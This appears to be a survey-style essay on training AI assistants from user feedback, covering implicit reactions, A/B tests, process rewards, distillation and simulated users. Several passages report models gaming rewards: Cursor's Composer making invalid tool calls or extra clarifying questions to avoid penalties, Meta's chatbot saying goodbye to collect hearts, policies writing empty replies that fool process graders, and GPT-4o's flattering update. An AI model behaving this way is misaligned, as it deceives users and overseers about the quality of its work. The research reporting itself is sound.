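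People also want different things. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted complaints and corrections from real conversations. A language model judged that only 47.9 per cent of them would apply to anyone asking the same question. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Training a shared model on that correction would push it towards vegan recipes for everybody. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on feedback from chat logs improved scores on one benchmark but not on a harder one, and these differences in what users want may be one reason.

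Longer tasks delay feedback. Users usually react within an hour when Composer suggests an edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work alone for hours before a user looks at the result. Each reaction will be more informative because the user will be judging finished work. But there will be fewer reactions, and if one takes more than five hours, Cursor may already have replaced the checkpoint it concerns. A single final score also gives little information about individual steps, so Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, partly with written hints about specific mistakes.

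A test at Meta showed that old data loses value after each update. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained two copies of one checkpoint by reinforcement learning, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. Both copies wrote new replies during training, so only the earlier turns of the conversations were out of date. In an A/B test, the amount of use per active user was 10.6 per cent higher for the copy trained on the newer conversations, and the share of periods in which people used the product at all was 1.6 per cent higher.

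Reward models also go out of date. One trained on labels collected up to November 2024 predicted only 54.6 per cent of annotators' choices in live chats in the December batch, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 66.9 per cent once the training data included that batch. Much academic work avoids the problem by training on fixed logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), for example, leaves learning from a continually updated assistant to future work.

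A developer with few users would have to keep one version of a model in service for years to collect enough ratings to test it, and by then the model would be obsolete. If the developer updates the model often, each version gets too few ratings for a test.

Privacy and safety rules further reduce the supply of usable conversations. Before annotation or training, Nie and colleagues remove personally identifying information from conversations and filter them for safety. They also cap each character's share at 3 per cent so that popular characters don't dominate. A developer whose assistant serves hospitals or law firms may have no right to train on its conversations.

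### What users' reactions measure

Most of these rewards come from implicit signals, which are things people do for their own reasons that also reveal something about a reply, such as accepting an edit, clicking a link, writing a longer message or coming back the next day. Even when people use a heart symbol, they are often ending the conversation rather than rating the reply.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used public conversations with BlenderBot, an earlier-generation chatbot from Meta, to train new models without extra labels. They used the length and sentiment of users' replies as signs of a good response. Human evaluators preferred the new models overall, but training for longer conversations could produce more controversial or unfriendly replies, perhaps because people argue back. Training for positive sentiment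 could make such replies less common.

Han and colleagues chose Love reactions because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later, and this link was stronger than the one for thumbs-up ratings. They also checked their reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions from real users.

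None of those ten versions had been through training to earn Love reactions. When Han and colleagues added the reward model's score to rewards for helpfulness and safety, the relationship between hearts and quality weakened:

| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
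| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and training made the chatbot say goodbye more often. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even to a user who had just typed gibberish. The chatbot also became more cheerful, which may account for some of the extra hearts. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

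That last change matters for an assistant that should sometimes ask before answering. Nie and colleagues found that users often don't press thumbs-up after an early clarifying question but do after the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings therefore scores long answers above clarifying questions.

Nie and colleagues list other flaws in these predictions. Users give thumbs-up ratings near the end of a chat, when flattery and good wishes are common. Some kinds of conversation attract far more positive reactions than others, so a model can score well by recognising the topic rather than the quality of the reply. It can also rely on how happy the user was before the reply. For these reasons, they use the predictions only as additional scores when choosing the best of several candidate replies as training examples, and not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

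Replies from version 12 of Nie and colleagues' model beat the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7 per cent of those scored by one trained on internal conversations. Use per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. This is the over-optimisation described in the previous section, in a product with millions of users. Nie and colleagues have since tried to keep the win rate on the user-traffic reward model below 65 per cent, and they treat a higher one as a warning.

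### Cheating by Composer

Cursor's rewards are closer to what users want, since a programmer who keeps an edit has usually found it useful. But in training, the model learned to exploit gaps in how the company computed those rewards.

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. If a successful attempt gets a reward of 1 and a failed one gets −1, an attempt with success probability *p* gets 2*p* − 1 on average, which is negative when the model fails more than half the time. Training therefore made valid attempts at such tasks less likely. Some of their probability shifted to invalid tool calls, which were never penalized, so Composer began to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

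In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could postpone a risky edit without a penalty by asking a clarifying question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became a worse choice than editing. The share of replies with edits fell until staff noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

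In both cases the reward had the same structure as Tab's, with a gain for success, a loss for failure and zero for doing neither. Cursor deliberately gave Tab zero for showing nothing, because that is often the right choice, but the zero in Composer's reward was an accident. The Love reward made Meta's chatbot ask too few questions, while Composer's reward made Composer ask too many, so a developer can't assume that learning from users will teach an assistant when to ask.

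### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company also thought the ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

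A small example shows how an extra reward can do this without replacing the original. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on user ratings, the flattering reply wins when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 0.29$$

Below that weight, the honest reply still scores higher. A second signal that also slightly favours flattery would lower that threshold, so two changes could each pass when tested alone but fail together.

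Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations, none of which measured flattery, looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it based on those results and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people rate a flattering reply highly, a reward based on ratings encourages flattery, and flattery also raises the score on a test based on ratings. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so it was not short of samples. More users would have made the test more precise but no better at detecting the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how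 people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The Decoder, reporting on a New York Times investigation, adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Cursor argues that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but is also easier to detect. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. In live use, people who are trying to get work done notice when an assistant stops being useful. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat each attempted hack as a bug report on the training system. Live training also avoids the errors introduced by simulating users, since a person is much harder to simulate than a computer.

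A video recommendation system provides some indirect support. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compared training on real users' behaviour with training on a reward model's predictions. Training on real behaviour raised watch time by 0.610 per cent and video views by 0.647 per cent, while training on the reward model's predictions raised them by 0.537 and 0.505 per cent. The differences are small, and watching more videos is not necessarily good for the viewer.

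Cursor's argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends on users being able to see what went wrong. A programmer can usually see that an edit doesn't work, but someone who asks for medical or personal advice may not discover for months that it was bad, and may have enjoyed receiving it. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), simulated customers couldn't see whether a service agent had completed their task, and 80 per cent of the attempts the model learned from were failures that a customer had thanked it for.

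The GPT-4o case supports both sides. Real use exposed the model's flattery within about three days of the full release, but the model had passed a test with real users before that release.

### What company tests can show

A/B tests are still the best available evidence on deployed assistants. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a reliable difference in behaviour must come from the difference between versions. Meta's test of the Love reward is especially informative because its three models differed only in the weight on that reward. The test of fresh and old conversations also isolates a single cause.

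Other published comparisons change several things at once. Composer, for example, became faster as well as better liked. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions they deployed after launch increased engagement, raising how regularly people used the product by up to 8.8 per cent and how much active users did by up to 19.4 per cent. They acknowledge that model updates don't account for all the product's growth over the period. Each of their tests lasted only a week, too short to show whether people get tired of a personality or come to depend on it.

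Companies choose which measurements to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the tests. The companies' accounts are more believable because they include some failures, but they may leave out others.

None of these companies has reported comparing the sample efficiency of the two kinds of feedback by training one copy of an assistant on live reactions and another on the same number of paid preference labels. The tests show that live reactions can improve an assistant at very large scale, but a developer with 1,000 conversations a day would also need to know how many reactions improve an assistant as much as one careful judgement.

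### What only the user knows

Better algorithms might reduce the number of reactions needed, but some information isn't in any existing data. Jackson and colleagues argue that, in the case of Tab, even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning would sometimes be unable to predict what a programmer will do next. The code so far may fit two plans equally well, and only the programmer knows which one is right.

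Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, extends this argument to whole markets. Millions of people reveal their preferences through what they choose, and the data doesn't exist until someone offers them the choice. No simulator can reproduce that data, however intelligent it is, and a tenfold gain in sample efficiency doesn't help when there are no relevant samples. Reed therefore argues that AI systems will have to learn many skills through deployment, and describes this part of the case as speculative.

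One objection is that a pretrained model has been trained on a vast amount of text about what people want. It can predict that someone asking for a week of dinners would like some variety and a shopping list. Training on many users can improve these predictions. The user then only has to supply what the model can't infer, which may be very little for a routine request.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to measure that remainder. They asked models to improve replies that users had criticised in real conversations, with and without seeing the criticism. A large model resolved the user's complaint in 70 per cent of cases without the criticism and 89 per cent with it, while a small one went from 26 to 53 per cent. Another language model judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and its verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. Its verdicts were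 much more reliable on errors that the researchers had planted, where feedback raised the large model's rate from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent. The same judging model also had to choose between the two revisions of each real reply. In cases where only the large model's revision made with the criticism had fixed the problem, it preferred that revision just 34 per cent of the time. A developer who relies on AI judges could therefore wrongly conclude that user feedback is useless.

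A user's message can supply the missing information much faster than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which carries at most one bit. Some researchers now train models on the text of these messages instead of reducing it to a score, as *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does with users' follow-ups.

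## Experiments with richer feedback than a single score

Users' messages are only one source of feedback richer than a single score. The simplest methods give partial credit, and the most detailed ones correct every token. The methods differ in where the extra information comes from, and therefore who pays to produce it.

### Partial credit for the final answer

The smallest change is to keep one score per episode but allow values between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a model with 0.8 billion weights that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The training questions require two to four linked facts, so the model often needs information from one page to choose its next search.

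Suppose the answer key has "New York City", and the five replies in a group are "New York", "New York State", "Boston", "Chicago" and "Albany". If only an exact match earns a reward, all five score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Jayadas and colleagues also tried a reward for overlapping words, which is the harmonic mean of the share of the reply's words that are in the key and the share of the key's words that are in the reply. "New York" then scores 0.8, "New York State" scores 0.67 and the others still score 0. A third version gave at least 0.1 to any reply in the right format.

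The untrained model matched the answer key exactly on 9.2 per cent of questions across seven benchmarks. After up to 180 training steps, the average over three runs was 27.1 per cent with the exact-match reward, 30.5 per cent with word overlap, and 30.7 per cent with word overlap plus the minimum for format. The exact-match reward produced the lowest score in all three sets of runs, even though the test measured exact matches.

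With only three sets of runs, there is a one-in-nine chance that one of the rewards would finish last every time even if the rewards made no difference. One exact-match run also caught up with a partial-credit run when training continued for longer. Exact-match training probably did worse because exact matches were too rare to produce varied rewards, but Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how often whole groups scored 0. On questions needing several facts, the model trained on exact matches failed to finish 22.8 per cent of its attempts, compared with 12.7 and 5.0 per cent for the other models. When it did finish, its answers were about as accurate as theirs.

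These partial marks come from the same answer key as the exact-match score, so they need no extra human data. However, Jayadas and colleagues cite an earlier study of larger search models in which the word-overlap reward did worse than exact match because the models stopped giving answers.

### Rewarding progress through a solution

A worked solution contains more information than an answer key. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, break one worked solution per problem into a list of intermediate results. They then cut each of the model's attempts into segments, and a judging model counts how many results on the list the attempt has reached by the end of each segment. If that count is $m_k$ after segment *k*, the segment's reward is

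$$r_k = m_k - m_{k-1}$$

Suppose an attempt has four segments. It reaches one result in the first and two more in the second, then goes wrong, so its rewards are 1, 2, 0 and 0. The first half gets credit even though the final answer is wrong. An attempt that reaches the right answer by another route gets the full reward, so copying the worked solution has no added benefit.

The benefit of richer feedback should grow with the length of the task. Fu and colleagues show that if a problem has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update based only on the final answer is proportional to $p^{n/2}$. Averaging over *N* attempts improves the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so the number of attempts needed to reach a given ratio is proportional to $p^{-n}$. At *p* = 0.8, going from 8 steps to 24 multiplies the number of attempts needed by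 about 36.

One study compared several kinds of feedback on artificial maths problems of different lengths, using a model with 1.7 billion weights and 400 million training tokens for each method.

| Feedback during training | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| A judge checks whether each segment is logical | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
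| The model teaches itself, with the solution in its prompt | 28.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Share of intermediate results, as one score | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Intermediate results, segment by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Segment rewards did slightly worse than a score for the final answer on the shortest problems, but more than doubled the success rate on the longest. Checking the logic of each segment did not help on the longer problems, because a step can be logical without bringing the solution closer.

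On real competition maths the advantage was less consistent. Training with segment rewards raised the score on AIME 2025 from 51.0 to 53.5 per cent, while rewards for the final answer raised it to 56.0. Supervised fine-tuning on the same worked solutions cut it to 9.8. Segment rewards were more useful on a set of problems that the base model had failed to solve in 16 attempts, where rewards for the final answer gave almost no signal.

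All of this extra information comes from the worked solutions, which a Gemini model wrote for the real maths problems. A developer without a stronger model would need people to write them.

### Grading steps and predicting success

A process reward model grades each step of a reply without a worked solution to compare it with. Developers train it on examples of good and bad steps, then use its scores as rewards. Guo, Yang and colleagues list this method among their unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a given step was correct. Automatic labels may not be accurate enough, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. The researchers also consider reward hacking inevitable once a model does the grading, and retraining the grader to keep up with the policy takes more computation. They did find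 the grader useful for picking the best of several finished replies.

Other experiments show how policies hack process rewards. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), some policies learned to write empty or nonsensical replies that the grader scored highly, and others wrote a single step and stopped. *Stop Summation* (2025) traced one case of single-step replies to a baseline that penalised replies with more steps, so the policy put everything into one very long step. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising while the agent's real success rate peaked and then fell. Adding a verifiable reward for the final answer helps, but in *Stop Summation* a run with both a verifiable reward and doubled process rewards still collapsed after 365 training steps.

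A grader can learn to check each step of a solution without step-by-step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a grader with 4 billion weights on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. The grader must check each step before predicting whether the final answer is correct, and it is rewarded only for that prediction. Training encourages careful checking because it makes the prediction more accurate.

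A value function estimates the chance that the whole reply will succeed, given the text so far. Each step's credit is the change in that estimate. If the estimate falls from 60 to 20 per cent after an arithmetic slip and rises to 80 per cent after the model corrects it, the slip gets −0.4 and the correction gets +0.6.

PPO's second network, the value network, makes these estimates, but Guo and colleagues left it out when training R1. It needs extra memory, and its task is harder for reasoning models because they often revise what they wrote earlier, so a mistake halfway through is weak evidence about the final answer. In a test on maths problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than the simpler method that compares each reply with its group's average. It nearly caught up when they raised a setting called λ from 0.95 to 1, which makes PPO rely less on the value network's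 step-by-step estimates. At 1, PPO uses the actual final reward for every token, and the network only supplies a baseline.

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, argue that the network has had too little information. Given only a partial reply, it has to infer both the right answer and how the policy is likely to continue. They therefore also give it other attempts at the same problem, with their scores. If six of eight other attempts passed, the network can start by estimating the chance of success at about 75 per cent, then adjust that estimate by comparing the new attempt with the ones that passed and failed.

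The network must not be given the score of the attempt it is evaluating, because it would then predict that score, and every advantage (the reward minus the prediction) would be zero. With this restriction, Manvi and colleagues report more accurate credit for individual tokens and faster improvement of the policy. The network can also learn from old attempts before the new training begins. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) instead has the value network write out its reasoning before it gives an estimate.

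Both methods use the same rewards as before and collect no new information about the task. The value network uses its pretraining to identify which parts of each attempt earned those rewards.

### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. The student writes a reply, and a teacher, usually a larger or better-trained model, reads it and calculates the probability that it would have given to each token. The advantage of a token is the difference

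$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 50 per cent and the teacher gives it 5 per cent, the advantage is −2.3. If both give it 90 per cent, the advantage is zero.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, illustrates this with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated the puzzle as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model gave low probabilities to the tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because the answer followed predictably from the earlier text.

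Supervised fine-tuning on replies written by the teacher also gives feedback on every token, but it covers only situations the teacher gets into. A student that makes an early mistake then has to continue from text unlike its training examples, and its errors can accumulate. On-policy distillation instead gives the student feedback on replies it wrote itself, including their mistakes.

Thinking Machines Lab compared it with both alternatives, using its own experiments and figures from Qwen3's developers. The scores are for AIME 2024.

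| Starting point | Alternative | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 model scoring 55.0 | Reinforcement learning: 67.6, using 17,920 processor-hours | 74.4, using 1,800 processor-hours |
| Qwen3 model scoring 60 after 400,000 examples | About 1.6 million more examples from a teacher: roughly 70 (extrapolated) | 70 with about 77,000 prompts, and 9 to 30 times less computation |
| Qwen3 base model | Reinforcement learning: 70 steps | The same level in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation |

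The low end of the range in the middle row applies when the teacher's examples already exist, and the high end includes writing them.

None of these figures includes the training that produced the teacher. In the last row, the teacher was the model produced by the 70 steps of reinforcement learning, so distillation could only reproduce what that run had already found. Thinking Machines Lab describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for good strategies. Once the search has found one, distillation can copy it into another model without repeating all the intermediate strategies.

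A teacher also reduces the number of prompts needed. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on one maths problem for 20 steps, with 256 replies per step and the teacher scoring every token. The student came close to the teacher's AIME score after these 5,120 replies. The single-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, used about 2 million replies, each marked only as a pass or a fail. The models and starting points also differed, so the ratio of 400 is only a rough guide to the effect of the richer feedback.

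Guo and colleagues found a similar advantage for ordinary distillation. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0 on AIME 2024. Another copy, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek-R1 helped produce, scored 72.6. They conclude that distillation is economical, but that surpassing human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

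The teacher's feedback isn't always helpful. In the artificial maths problems above, a model that acted as its own teacher, with the solution in its prompt, learned much less from its own feedback on 8-step problems than from a score for the final answer. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of later research, reports that token-by-token comparison can be brittle on long tasks. One possible reason is that a student's confused text is also unfamiliar to the teacher, which makes the teacher's probabilities less reliable when it continues that text. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues at Apple write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it remains unclear when the signal helps, when it hurts and which teacher a developer should use.

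### Learning from the user's next message

An assistant's users may want things that no teacher knows about. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening and colleagues (March 2026) train a model on users' follow-up messages, without a stronger model, a reward model or preference labels. The method relies on language models' existing ability to revise a reply after a complaint.

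Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants a "YES" or "NO" answer. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet." and the user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." The training program now calculates the probability of each token in the original reply twice. The first calculation uses the conversation as it stood when the assistant replied. The second adds the user's complaint to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The advantage of token $y_i$ is the change:

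$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here *x* is the conversation before the reply and *o* is the user's next message. The probabilities below are invented to show how this might work.

| Token | Before the complaint | After the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 60% | 75% | +0.22 |
| , | 70% | 5% | −2.64 |
| water | 80% | 40% | −0.69 |
| is | 90% | 80% | −0.12 |
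| wet | 95% | 90% | −0.05 |

The comma gets the largest penalty because the assistant should have stopped there. After "YES, water", the rest of the reply is nearly inevitable with or without the complaint. "YES" becomes more likely, whereas a thumbs-down would have made the whole reply less likely, including the correct answer.

This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with more information. The user says that only one word was wanted, and the model's earlier training lets it work out what that implies for each token. The computation is modest because the model rereads an existing reply instead of writing new ones.

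Many follow-up messages aren't feedback. For example, a user who receives a draft email may then ask for 27 × 4. In the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, such messages hardly changed the probabilities, so the advantages were close to zero. When the user instead asked for a more formal version of the email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large penalties.

They tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Their main training set was a subset chosen for signs of feedback, with 14,000 conversations that included a follow-up. These supplied about 50,000 interactions, each with the conversation so far, a reply and the next message. They also trained one model on a random selection of the same size.

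| Test | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Curated conversations | Random conversations | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Curated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
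| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

"Untrained" here means before this extra training, since both models were already capable assistants. The larger model improved on every test with the curated data. The smaller one gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on the hard prompts, which are mostly maths and programming. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest the method works best when a model can reliably interpret the user's message. Two Olmo models improved by only about a point on AlpacaEval.

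The gains can't come from copying ChatGPT's replies, because fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model directly on those replies lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the replies, so the experiment trained each model on another model's mistakes. It did not test the intended use, in which an assistant learns from reactions to its own replies. It also didn't compare the method with training on the same number of preference labels, so it doesn't show how much human data the method saves.

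A small developer could collect this much data, at least without curation. WildChat conversations average 2.54 turns, or about 1.5 follow-up messages each. An assistant with 1,000 similar conversations a day would collect 50,000 interactions in about a month, whereas collecting 19,600 explicit ratings would take 980 days by the earlier calculation. The curated collection kept only about 3 per cent of conversations, so the same assistant would need nearly two years to build a curated collection of that size.

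Learning from complaints also carries a risk similar to the GPT-4o case. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken, a model that tends to give in will assign that answer a lower probability when it rereads its reply. Training will then make the model less likely to give that answer to anyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell helpful feedback from attempts to steer the model towards bad behaviour.

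### Rewritten replies and written hints

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, by Jin and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, uses the same kind of conversation to create preference pairs. In WildChat's multi-turn conversations, they found that 26.5 per cent of user messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while 1.25 per cent expressed satisfaction. When a user asks for statistics, for example, the model rewrites its previous reply to include them. Direct preference optimization then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original.

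Most requests have no useful follow-up. For these, the researchers summarise what a user has tended to want in past conversations. They then generate 64 replies to a new request and have a reward model score each one using the summary. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form a pair.

They tested both methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. A judging model used part of each test user's history to predict whether that user would prefer the new model's reply or ChatGPT's original one.

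| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9 |
| Rewrites without seeing the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7 |
| Rewrites using the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2 |
| Reward model without the user's history | 47.9% | 77.0 |
| Reward model with the user's history | 51.3% | 77.9 |

Most of the improvement would have happened without the users' feedback. Rewriting replies from scratch raised the preference rate by 13.8 points, and the feedback added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval, which is not specific to any user, feedback or history added less than a point. User information helped most in tailoring replies to the individual.

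Much of the remaining information came from a reward model. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor prompts and rewrites that seemed worse than the original. Without this filtering, the gain on their user-based test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. The method therefore depends on earlier preference labels as well as on the users. In a small check, ten people each compared replies to 50 conversation turns. They preferred the two trained models to the original model in 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of cases.

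Hints can also target one moment in a long task. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include hundreds of tool calls. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets a "Tool not found" error, tries something else and may still finish the task, so the mistake barely affects the final reward.

Cursor's training program inserts a short hint at that point, such as a reminder of which tools are available. With the hint in its prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the missing tool and a higher one to a suitable replacement. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards those it gives with it, for that turn only. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole attempt. Cursor used hints for coding style and communication as well as for tool errors.

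As with follow-up messages, the model's earlier training lets it turn a short hint into a correction for many tokens. Cursor supplies the hints, so it has to notice the mistake and decide what the model should have known. Cursor doesn't report how much data or computation the hints saved.

### Keeping the lesson in the context

A model that can revise its reply after reading a complaint has, in a sense, already learned from it. A developer can put the lesson in the model's context next time without changing the weights. This is in-context learning, and it can work after a single example.

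Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) has a model write a note about why an attempt failed and read it before trying again. GEPA (Agrawal et al., 2025) improves the instructions a model receives on every task. It runs the model on a few examples and collects the full record, including error messages and comments from the evaluator. A language model then reads the record, diagnoses what went wrong and proposes new instructions. GEPA keeps several versions of the instructions that do well on different examples and revises those further.

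Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA on four tasks with reinforcement learning that used 24,000 rollouts. GEPA scored higher on average with up to 35 times fewer rollouts, or about 700 in the best case. A written error message contains much more than one bit of information, and the model that reads it already knows a great deal about the task. But 24,000 rollouts is a short run compared with the experiments described earlier, which used up to 2 million. The comparison shows that rewriting instructions gives faster early progress, but it does not show what a longer reinforcement learning run would have achieved.

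Jayadas and colleagues' search model benefited from both better instructions and reinforcement learning. Before any training, replacing a long set of instructions with a short one multiplied its score by 6.6, and choosing the best of 12 variants multiplied it by about another 1.7. Together these changes imply a rise from around 0.8 per cent to 9.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to about 30 per cent. Better instructions had made existing abilities usable, but changing the weights contributed most of the final score in percentage points.

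Descriptions of a user can be less effective than instructions for a task. When Jin and colleagues added a summary of the user's preferences to the untrained Llama model's prompt, judges found its replies slightly more personal but worse at following the request, and its overall score fell from 32.5 to 31.3. The model had to learn how to use these summaries. After it was trained on rewrites with them in the prompt, adding a summary raised its score from 52.0 to 54.9.

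Kleine Buening and colleagues compared changing a model's weights to suit a user with describing the user's preferences in the prompt. In their test, another model played a user who wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. After 200 messages from this user, the retrained model beat its original version in more than 95 per cent of comparisons. It did at least as well as the original model with a full description of the preferences in its prompt. The description worked immediately, but somebody had to know the preferences to write it.

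Short notes cost little to use. At the $0.50 per million input tokens that Cursor charges for Composer 2.5, adding 1,000 tokens of notes to 1,000 requests a day costs about $180 a year. But including everything that a large number of users have written would be expensive. The feedback messages that Jin and colleagues found average 272 characters, or roughly 70 tokens, so 50,000 of them would fill about 3.4 million tokens and add $1.70 to each reply at the same price. A developer has to select or summarise them instead, and the model can't use anything that the summary leaves out or the memory system fails to retrieve.

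Notes do have the advantage that deleting one undoes its effect, whereas changes to the weights are harder to contain. Thinking Machines Lab trained an assistant on its internal documents, which raised the assistant's score on questions about the company from 18 to 43 per cent but lowered its score for following instructions from 85 to 45. Mixing in ordinary chat data limited the damage, giving scores of 36 on the company questions and 79 on following instructions. The lab then used the assistant's earlier version as the teacher for on-policy distillation, on prompts unrelated to the documents. The instruction score recovered to 83, and the assistant answered 41 per cent of the company questions correctly.

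## Experiments with simulated users

A developer with few users can train an assistant with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. Like a learned world model in a game, the simulator provides practice without using up real interactions. The benefit depends on how closely the simulator behaves like a person.

### The training loop

In the dinner-planning example, one round of training would go like this:

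1. The developer puts a goal in the simulator's prompt, such as a week of cheap dinners without nuts. The assistant never sees this goal.
2. The simulator writes, "Can you plan my dinners for next week?" The assistant replies, the simulator responds as the user, and they continue until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a limit.
3. A program, or a judging model that knows the goal, scores the result.
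4. The training program runs several conversations with the same goal and applies policy gradient to the assistant's messages, with the average score as the baseline. The simulator's messages serve only as context.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, took their simulated users' goals from real conversations in WildChat. A language model read each conversation and summarised what the user had wanted. The simulated user could send at most five messages, and two judging models each scored the resulting conversation from 0 to 10.

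This loop avoids one of the main obstacles to learning from live users, because the developer can restart a simulated conversation from the same point as often as they like. It also scores the whole conversation, so an assistant that never asks about allergies can lose reward even if the simulated user doesn't complain.

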